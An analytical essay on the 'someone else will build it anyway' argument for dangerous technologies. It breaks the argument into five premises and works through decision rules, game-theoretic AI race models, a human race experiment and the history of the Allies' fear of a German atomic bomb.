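# The "Someone Else Will Build It Anyway" Argument for Dangerous Technologies

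## The argument and the five premises it needs

People who build dangerous technologies often defend the work by saying that a rival would otherwise build them first. Sam Altman made this argument in an email of 25 May 2015 to Elon Musk, with whom he founded the AI company OpenAI later that year. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from later court records.

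The argument is much older than OpenAI. Physicists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one. Governments use the argument about other governments, companies about their competitors, and scientists about whoever would take the job if they turned it down. Critics reply that it can excuse nearly anything, and that rivals who all reason this way create the race each claims only to have joined. Defenders reply that some rivals were real, and that leaving a dangerous technology to the worst of them is also a choice.

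Much of the present dispute concerns AI, so a few terms need explaining. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions are stricter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests the gap could perhaps be as large as that between humans and frogs or fieldmice. Neither term has a precise boundary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and while many people now expect AGI within a decade, Rendall and colleagues cite a few who hold that it has already arrived.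 A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows, with "we" standing for whoever is deciding whether to build.

1. The rival premise: if we do not build the technology, a rival will, and soon. It fails if the rival is not trying, cannot succeed or is many years away.
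2. The independence premise: our building it does not make the rival's building likelier, faster, easier or more reckless. It fails if the rival starts or hurries because we did, or learns from our work how to do it.
3. The ranking premise: it is better that we have the technology first than that the rival does. It fails if the rival would handle it no worse than we would, or if coming first brings no advantage worth having.
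4. The no-alternative premise: nothing short of building it, such as an agreement or a defence, would protect us as well. It fails if one of those would work at less risk.
5. The moral premise: if the other four premises hold, building the technology is justified. It fails if some acts are wrong even when refusing them would change nothing.

The conclusion that building the technology is justified follows from the premises, so all the disagreement is over whether the premises are true. People who use the argument rarely state all five. In his email, for example, Altman did not mention how Google might respond to a new competitor.

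The case for racing to AGI has the same gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions that usually support it: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever controls it alone gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else; that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. These assumptions cover the rival and ranking premises but leave out the independence and no-alternative premises, and much of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reply challenges those two. They argue that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, and that it can still deter or bargain with those that are tempted to.

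The argument needs the words "and soon" in the rival premise. Almost anything will happen over a long enough future, as borretti.me's *On Inevitability* points out, but it does not follow that someone should build it today. If the rival needs twenty years, abstaining leaves twenty years in which someone may develop a defence or negotiate a treaty.

A recent change in company policy shows how the independence premise can become doubtful. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies to its models. The earlier version committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because it thinks that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP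 v3.0*, welcomes the company's honesty about what it can deliver but raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have made its rivals' conduct worse by a decision it based on that conduct.

There is a little experimental evidence for this kind of feedback. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a stylised race in which they could develop safely or unsafely, and the strongest predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. I would not rely heavily on this finding, because it came from exploratory analysis after both of the experiment's pre-registered hypotheses had failed.

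As for the ranking premise, most technologies do not reward the country that gets there first. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody much cares who won the electricity race or the car race, because every developed country ended up with both and the balance of power barely moved. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI would resemble them only if it began improving itself so fast that a lead of months became unbeatable overnight, and in that case its makers would have no time to correct a system that had gone wrong. This weakens the case for putting off safety work to win the race, because the scenario in which winning matters is also the one in which safety work is most urgent. The weak point in this argument is its sharp division between two scenarios, since a lead could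 matter a good deal in a war without being unbeatable.

### Four versions of the argument

"Someone else will do it" can mean at least four things, and they lean on different premises.

Sometimes the speaker means only that if one person or firm declines a task, another will do it with much the same result. This claim is called replaceability. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's example is a scientist who takes a job in weapons research on the ground that someone else would take it otherwise. Because replaceability treats the two builders as equals, it does not need the ranking premise, but it can show at most that building does no extra harm. The builder must therefore have some other motive for building. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that AI companies think "If we don't do it, somebody else will", and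 that there is also "the desire to make tons of money".

Pre-emption is the stronger claim that the rival is worse than us, which makes building the technology close to a duty rather than merely excusable. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued this way when it said that a halt to superintelligence by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). This argument depends mostly on the ranking premise. The builder must also have a fair chance of coming first, since one who comes second has added a competitor without stopping anyone.

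A third group of builders say they need the technology to prepare a defence. In AI the claim is usually about safety research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for it: results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. These builders need the technology early enough for the defence to be ready, but they don't need to have it first. They do have to show that nothing less than the dangerous technology itself would be enough, which is a demanding form of the no-alternative premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined defence with pre-emption in 2024 when he wrote that a healthy American lead could be partly "cashed in" for extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes a government willing to use its lead that way, and they see little sign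 of one in Washington.

Companies often make a simpler version of the argument, which is that they would lose the market if they held back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models this with two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its competitor's improves, while the risk of disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. A firm in that position has a real reason to keep up, but the loss it fears is its own. To support the moral premise, it must also explain why the rest of the world should run a risk to prevent that loss. Companies often answer that they are more careful than the competitor who would take their customers, but this switches to the pre-emption argument.

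The question of whose losses count also comes up between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. The moral claim requires the nation's victory to be much better for the world as a whole.

### A simple decision rule

The pre-emption version fits into a single inequality. Let p be the chance that the rival builds the technology if we abstain. If we build, let w be the chance that we are first and r the chance that the rival is. Let L_U be the loss to expect from the technology in our hands and L_R the loss to expect from it in theirs. On average, abstaining costs p × L_R and building costs w × L_U + r × L_R, so building is better when

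p × L_R > w × L_U + r × L_R

Suppose, for illustration, that L_R is 100 and L_U is 40, so the technology is dangerous in anyone's hands but worse in the rival's. Suppose also that if we build, we have a 70% chance of coming first (w = 0.7, r = 0.3). The expected loss is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58 if we build and 100p if we abstain, so building is better only if p is above 0.58. If p is 0.9, building reduces the expected loss from 90 to 58. If p is 0.3, building nearly doubles it, from 30 to 58. This is because w and r add up to 1, so someone is certain to have the technology if we build, whereas abstaining leaves a 70% chance that nobody will.

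Holding r at 0.3 while p varies is crude, because a rival who probably won't build probably won't beat us either. Suppose instead that a rival who builds finishes before us a third of the time, so r = p/3. The threshold for p then drops to 0.5. At p = 0.3, the expected loss from building is 46, still well above the 30 from abstaining.

When w and r add up to 1, the rule rearranges to

p > 1 − w × (1 − L_U / L_R)

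If the two losses are equal, building is the better choice only if p exceeds 1, which is impossible. Replaceability alone therefore never favors building in this model, and even when the rival is certain to build, the two choices only tie. If p is exactly 1, building is better whenever L_U is smaller than L_R and we have any chance of coming first. The word "inevitable" matters so much because once an audience accepts that p is 1, a speaker only has to show that the rival is somewhat worse, rather than much worse.

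### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out the technology's benefits, which are a large part of the case for AGI. Supporters expect it to bring cures for diseases and much faster economic growth. The rule also assumes that our building doesn't change r or either of the losses, so it takes the independence premise for granted. The table uses invented figures to alter the example and show how much these omissions matter.

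| Change to the example | Expected loss if we build | Expected loss if we abstain | Building pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 100 × p | 0.58 |
| A benefit of 30, whoever builds | 28 | 70 × p | 0.40 |
| The rival speeds up because we build, so w = r = 0.5 | 70 | 100 × p | 0.70 |
| Haste adds a quarter to both losses if we build | 72.5 | 100 × p | 0.73 |
| The rival speeds up and haste adds a quarter | 87.5 | 100 × p | 0.88 |

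When both reactions are included, even a 90% chance that the rival builds gives only a weak case for building (87.5 against 90). The row for haste represents a mechanism that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they get less safety work done at every level of capability.

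L_U and L_R also each combine the harm the owner would do with the technology on purpose and the harm that would follow if the owner lost control of it. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over a superintelligence as a public cost, one that falls on developer and rival alike. If 30 points of each loss in the example are shared in this way, doubling the shared part to 60 makes L_U 70 and L_R 130. The bar then rises from 0.58 to 0.68, because who is first matters less when the shared danger is larger. It would still be a mistake to treat defeat by a rival as equal to the shared catastrophe. The race model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) does so for simplicity, but the paper concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

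The rule compares only two options, building and abstaining. Suppose p is 0.9 and an agreement that adds 5 points of loss would lower it to 0.5. The expected loss with the agreement is 55, slightly better than the 58 from building, so the no-alternative premise is false even though the rival premise looked strong. The rule also doesn't cover whether a person may do the lesser harm at all, which depends on the moral premise.

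Finally, the argument treats p as unaffected by what we do. But a rival is also deciding whether to build, often by the same calculation with the two losses swapped, and its estimate of what we will do depends partly on what it sees us doing. So two governments can each put p at 0.9 only because the other has.

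## Models of rivals deciding whether to build

Game theory studies decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In the simplest models, two players each choose whether to build or hold back, and each ranks the four possible outcomes. The tables below give the ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with ours first and the rival's second.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

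People who say a rival leaves them no choice usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We build | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Building lifts us from 3 to 4 if the rival holds back and from 1 to 2 if the rival builds. A self-interested player should therefore build, and for that player the argument is valid. The premise that the rival will build is unnecessary, because the player would build even if the rival were certain to hold back. People who make the argument often add that they would gladly stop if everyone else did, but if they mean it, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

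The rivals are in a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Similarly, each rival prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back, and races if it does not.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
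| We build | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the rival premise does affect which choice is better. If we treat the ranks as amounts, and p is again the chance that the rival builds, then holding back is worth 4 − 3p on average and building is worth 3 − p. Building is better only if p is above one half. Two governments that each put p at 0.9 will therefore both build, while two that each put it at 0.1 will both hold back, and in either case each government will have predicted its rival correctly. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

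The ranks leave out everyone but the two players, so even in a prisoner's dilemma the moral premise is still open.

### Which game AI developers are in

*The AI race may be either game, depending on how likely the technology is to destroy its builders.* *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, derives this from a model with two sides. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side builds a superintelligence, it escapes control with probability d, and both sides get the disastrous payoff D. Otherwise the builder gets W for winning and the other side gets L for losing. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

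Building alone is then worth (1 − d) × W + d × D. This is negative once d exceeds W / (W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the disaster. Neither side then wants to build if its rival holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold risk is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal.

L does not appear in the formula, and the post correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing does make trust harder. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster costs 9 and d is 20%. If losing costs 1, holding back is the better choice as long as p is below about 0.56. If losing costs 5, p has to be below about 0.29. So someone who dreads the rival's victory can agree that the race is a stag hunt and still build on a fairly modest suspicion that the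 rival will.

The size of W is also open to dispute. A commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks that way would accept a much higher d.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gets a similar result for the United States and China. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but each side's best move is sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds an existential risk that accumulates as the race goes on. This fits other writers' claim that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

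### When racing is worst for the racer too

In both of these games, the best response to a rival who builds is to build too. Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers the previous summer, argued in Time in 2023 that this may not hold for AI. In a classic arms race, one side can get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a side can lose by rushing. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that he himself could sprint more carefully.

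Grace doesn't give a table, but one version of her case looks like this:

| Thin ice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| We build | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the rival builds, joining in lowers our payoff from 2 to 1, so the rival premise can be true and the conclusion still false. This requires a second racer to add enough danger to outweigh its chance of winning. Suppose once more that winning is worth 1, losing costs 1 and disaster costs 9, with a 20% risk of disaster if one side builds. Joining the race is then a mistake if it raises the risk above about 29%. That isn't an enormous increase, but nobody knows how much danger a second racer adds, and Grace offers no estimate. She lists what the answer depends on, including how much safety slower work buys, how far one side's precautions protect everybody, and whether coming second is a small loss or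 a catastrophe.

She also warns that the people racing may not share the public's payoffs. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot.

The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found something similar in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, firms race above a critical market size even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed, which makes disaster more likely when AGI arrives.

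### A model of how carefully rivals build

In the two-by-two games, each rival chooses whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) assumes that every team builds and models how many precautions each takes.

Each team starts with a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

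The remaining parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. A losing team gets 1 − e if the winner's AI works. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures how strongly a team believes the ranking premise, not whether the premise is true.

How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, with n as the number of teams and safety never going above 1:

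- Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own. Every team chooses μ / (e × n).
- Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses x / (e × (n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- Everyone knows everyone's capability. The leading team chooses its lead over the second team, divided by e.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research teams at the time did not know their own capability. The teams knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was.

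The formula for full information follows from the second team's choice. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its payoff is also just below s − Δ, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

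The leader's payoff is s, so it chooses as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, which is Δ / e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2, which is the same as the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by staying where it is. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can choose complete safety.

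This leaves both teams worse off. In the example with enmity 0.5, complete safety would give the leader a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4 and the second team 0.5 instead of 0.2. The leader can't choose it because the second team would then take fewer precautions and win.

### More teams and more information

Averaging over all the capabilities teams might have gives an overall risk of disaster. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2, which means that the largest possible gap in capability between teams counts twice as much as giving up all precautions.

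| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every column. This counts against the independence premise, since a company that enters the race to be the careful one also adds a team. However, adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

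More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in every row. The reason is clearest when two teams discover that they are level. The lead is then zero, so the leader's safety is zero too. When capability counts for little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information, but neither is ever safer than complete ignorance.

A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), qualifies this result. It finds that revealing rivals' capabilities may lead states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close. Even an accurate warning that a rival is right behind can therefore make a race more dangerous.

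Enmity is easier to change than capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the loser also values. Suppose the firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as an enmity of about 0.28 would without the pledge, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.72 instead of 0.4. However, a firm with that much money might also have the power to break its promise.

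### Repeated races and when regulation helps

Real developers make safety decisions many times and can imitate competitors who are doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with a race of many rounds. A player who takes safety precautions pays for them and moves at speed 1. A player who skips them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s (which stood for safety earlier), but may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The probability of disaster is d for a player who never takes precautions, and it falls in proportion to how often a player takes them. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and others take them in the first round and then copy their opponent's last move.

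If the final prize is close and far larger than the earnings along the way, two unsafe players share it s times as quickly as two safe ones would, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − d. Joint safety is therefore better for both when

d > 1 − 1/s

That doesn't mean safety will spread. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and others copy its success. Han and colleagues show that safe behavior wins out only when

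d > 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk is between them, the players would all be better off developing safely but end up developing unsafely, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, the danger is enough to make players develop safely without rules. Below 0.33, players gain from taking risks, and rules would do them more harm than good. With more players, the range that needs regulation widens until no level of risk makes them develop safely by choice, because a single unsafe player is enough to win the race.

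The advice can reverse if the prize would take a very long time to reach. Earnings in each round then matter more than finishing first, and safe play can prevail even where the players would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging faster, riskier innovation in such cases. But they measure welfare as the players' average payoff. A risk that benefits developers may still be bad for people who would suffer the disaster and get no share of the prize.

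The result also depends on who competes with whom. In Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe play becomes much less common when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Arranging the players in an even grid makes almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that in the uneven network, rules for the small, well-connected minority could influence everyone.

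### An experiment with human players

Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the repeated race model, tested a version of it on paid volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

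Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

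Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. A player's risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Changing the maximum risk changed the game's expected payoffs. The table uses the experiment's payoffs to give the expected total for a player who always plays safe or always plays unsafe in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

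| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

When the risk is 10%, two players who both race do slightly better than two who both play safe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form a stag hunt. Between about 13% and 51%, which the experiment did not test, they would form a prisoner's dilemma. Participants could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which makes unsafe play more tempting than it is in the payoff table. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it brings only a 10% risk of a setback.

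Two pre-registered hypotheses failed. One was that people would play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and the other was that their taste for gambling would predict their choices. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 64% in a 10% group that the researchers added later. That difference is hard to interpret because the 10% group played at a different time and had a different makeup. South Africans made up 69% of it but only 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the maximum risk was not statistically significant.

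In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent's previous move was unsafe as when it was safe.

The finding in the title, that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, has weaker support. It is clearest when both players had just played safe, where each step of lead was associated with a drop of about a quarter in the odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out how each participant played the first round. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to do it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the estimates as effects of one round's move on the next, so "drives" is too strong a word.

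In theory, the competitor that is behind will not always gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

The experiment shows that people can answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves even when they aren't especially drawn to risk. If firms and governments respond to each other in a similar way, one side's recklessness could spread. But the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be in a company with a board, regulators and a reputation to protect, or in a government with allies and years to decide. It also can't show that competition causes unsafe development, because every participant had a rival, leaving no comparison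 group.

The setback also threatened only the winner, so when the risk was high, a participant could do better by staying behind on purpose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster ruins everyone, including the losers. Participants also saw their opponent's exact position after every round, whereas a government or company usually has to guess how far its rival has got, or whether the rival is trying at all.

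## The German atomic bomb: a feared rival that was not close

The United States and Britain began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. German scientists studied nuclear reactors throughout the Second World War, but Germany never seriously tried to build a bomb, and its government never ordered the enormous factories that one would have required. The Allies' belief that they had a close rival was therefore false for most of the time they relied on it. They had good reasons for the belief at the start, however, and were not certain it was wrong until 1945.

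### Why the fear was reasonable

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin by bombarding them with neutrons. Physicists soon saw that each split might release more neutrons, which would split more atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter was dated 2 August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland. In March 1940 two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum in Birmingham explaining how a bomb could be made from nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium.

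The refugees knew German physics firsthand. Many of the people who later built the American bomb had studied or worked with Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate they expected to lead a German project. There were also worrying signs from Germany. According to Preston's student thesis, *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (2016), a conference in Berlin in April 1939 led to a ban on exporting uranium compounds. In May 1940 American newspapers reported that every German scientist in the field had been ordered to drop all other research. That report was wrong, but German scientists were working on uranium, and the army had taken charge of them when war broke out. The conquest of Norway in 1940 gave Germany the world's only large plant for making heavy water, which can slow neutrons in a reactor.

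German reactor research was still not obviously behind in mid-1942. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) note in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that experimental reactors in Leipzig and Chicago first multiplied neutrons within a month or two of each other, although neither could yet sustain a chain reaction.

Some of the scientists wanted a bomb only as a deterrent. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, thought of the possibility early in 1939 and agonized for months over whether to work on it. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that he eventually justified the work as a way to stop Hitler from using a German bomb, and that Germany's rapid conquest of Poland settled his doubts. A deterrent only has to be ready by the time the enemy has a bomb, so starting early could make sense even to someone who doubted that Germany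 was ahead.

### Opposite decisions in 1942

In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, German scientists were ordered to stop any research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. The Army Ordnance Office reviewed its uranium work in February 1942 and handed it over to the civilian Reich Research Council. The review's report described plutonium, a new element that a reactor would produce, as a promising explosive, but the prospects of making any could not yet be assessed. By June, Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, had concluded that trying to build an atomic bomb was futile, and he put his resources into the V-2 rocket instead.

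That same summer the United States moved from research to production. Its program to build the bomb, the Manhattan Project, formally began in August 1942.

American fear of a German bomb peaked at about the same time. On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, sent an urgent memo to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He added that "we dare not discount their knowledge".

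Compton had no intelligence about the German program, and his memo asked for some. He inferred what Germany might be doing from what American scientists had learned about the bomb. As they became more confident that they could build one, he became more afraid that Germany already was. The Americans raised their estimate of p, the chance that the rival builds, because of their own progress, though they had learned little about the rival. The memo also suited Compton, who wanted his own program to go faster, but his fear seems to have been genuine.

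Compton wrongly assumed that two countries with similar knowledge would make similar decisions. The Germans knew that a bomb might be possible, but they judged the work harder and riskier than the Americans did. Compton was also too optimistic about the technology. The first American bomb exploded in July 1945, about a year later than he expected and nearly three years after the Manhattan Project began. At that pace, Germany would have needed a full-scale program by 1940 to have a bomb in 1943.

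The Germans, by contrast, underestimated the Americans. They thought building a bomb was too big a job for themselves and concluded that nobody else was likely to manage it either. After Germany's defeat, British intelligence held ten of its leading nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg first suggested that some American amateur had bluffed the authorities. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, concludes that the news probably genuinely surprised most of them. They had believed that their reactor research was ahead of everyone else's and that the Allies would want to buy it. The recordings are difficult to use as evidence because the German originals have apparently disappeared and some of the scientists said very little.

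German ignorance did help the Allies in one way, by protecting the independence premise, because a rival can't respond to a project it doesn't know about. In early 1945 German intelligence was still sending basic questions about American heavy water and uranium to a radio station the FBI controlled.

### What the Allies learned, and when

British intelligence had better networks in Germany than the Americans did, including Paul Rosbaud, a spy at the scientific publisher Springer. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German program was making no real progress toward a bomb. They could account for Heisenberg's movements too easily for him to be leading a major secret project, and they saw no construction on the scale a bomb would need.

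Scientific journals supported this conclusion. Popp and colleagues point out that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Many were by people whom any bomb project would have needed, and who evidently had time for other subjects. Peierls read the German literature during the first years of the war and found it reassuring. Allied scientists, by contrast, had stopped publishing on fission. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed this in 1942 and correctly guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

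A government can plant a paper or let its scientists publish to conceal its progress. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, raised this possibility in March 1944 when he read a German article about the half-life of uranium. The open publication suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was not ready to accept the British conclusion. On 17 January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but that the evidence was "indirect and negative" and he could not treat it as final while some facts suggested otherwise. The Germans reportedly had enough raw material, and their scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. Groves wanted these facts explained before he would disregard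 the danger.

In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that the United States "had been in a serious race with Germany" early in the effort. He was now using the German threat to justify work already done. Bush, who was at the June meeting, thought the Americans were probably well ahead because of the bombing of German industry.

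The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a US Army unit that followed the advancing troops to look for German atomic work. Its scientific head was the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit. His team studied captured documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944, after examining material in Strasbourg, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time, but he still wanted further confirmation. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies seized the remaining German materials and scientists in spring 1945.

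### Why finding nothing was not enough

Groves had a reasonable point about evidence. Failing to find a secret project makes it less likely that the project exists, but how much less depends on how easily a searcher could have missed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Groves began by thinking there was a 50% chance of a German project, and that British intelligence had a 20% chance of missing a real one. When the British found nothing, the probability should have fallen to about 17%. It would have fallen to 1% only if the chance of missing a real project were about 1%.

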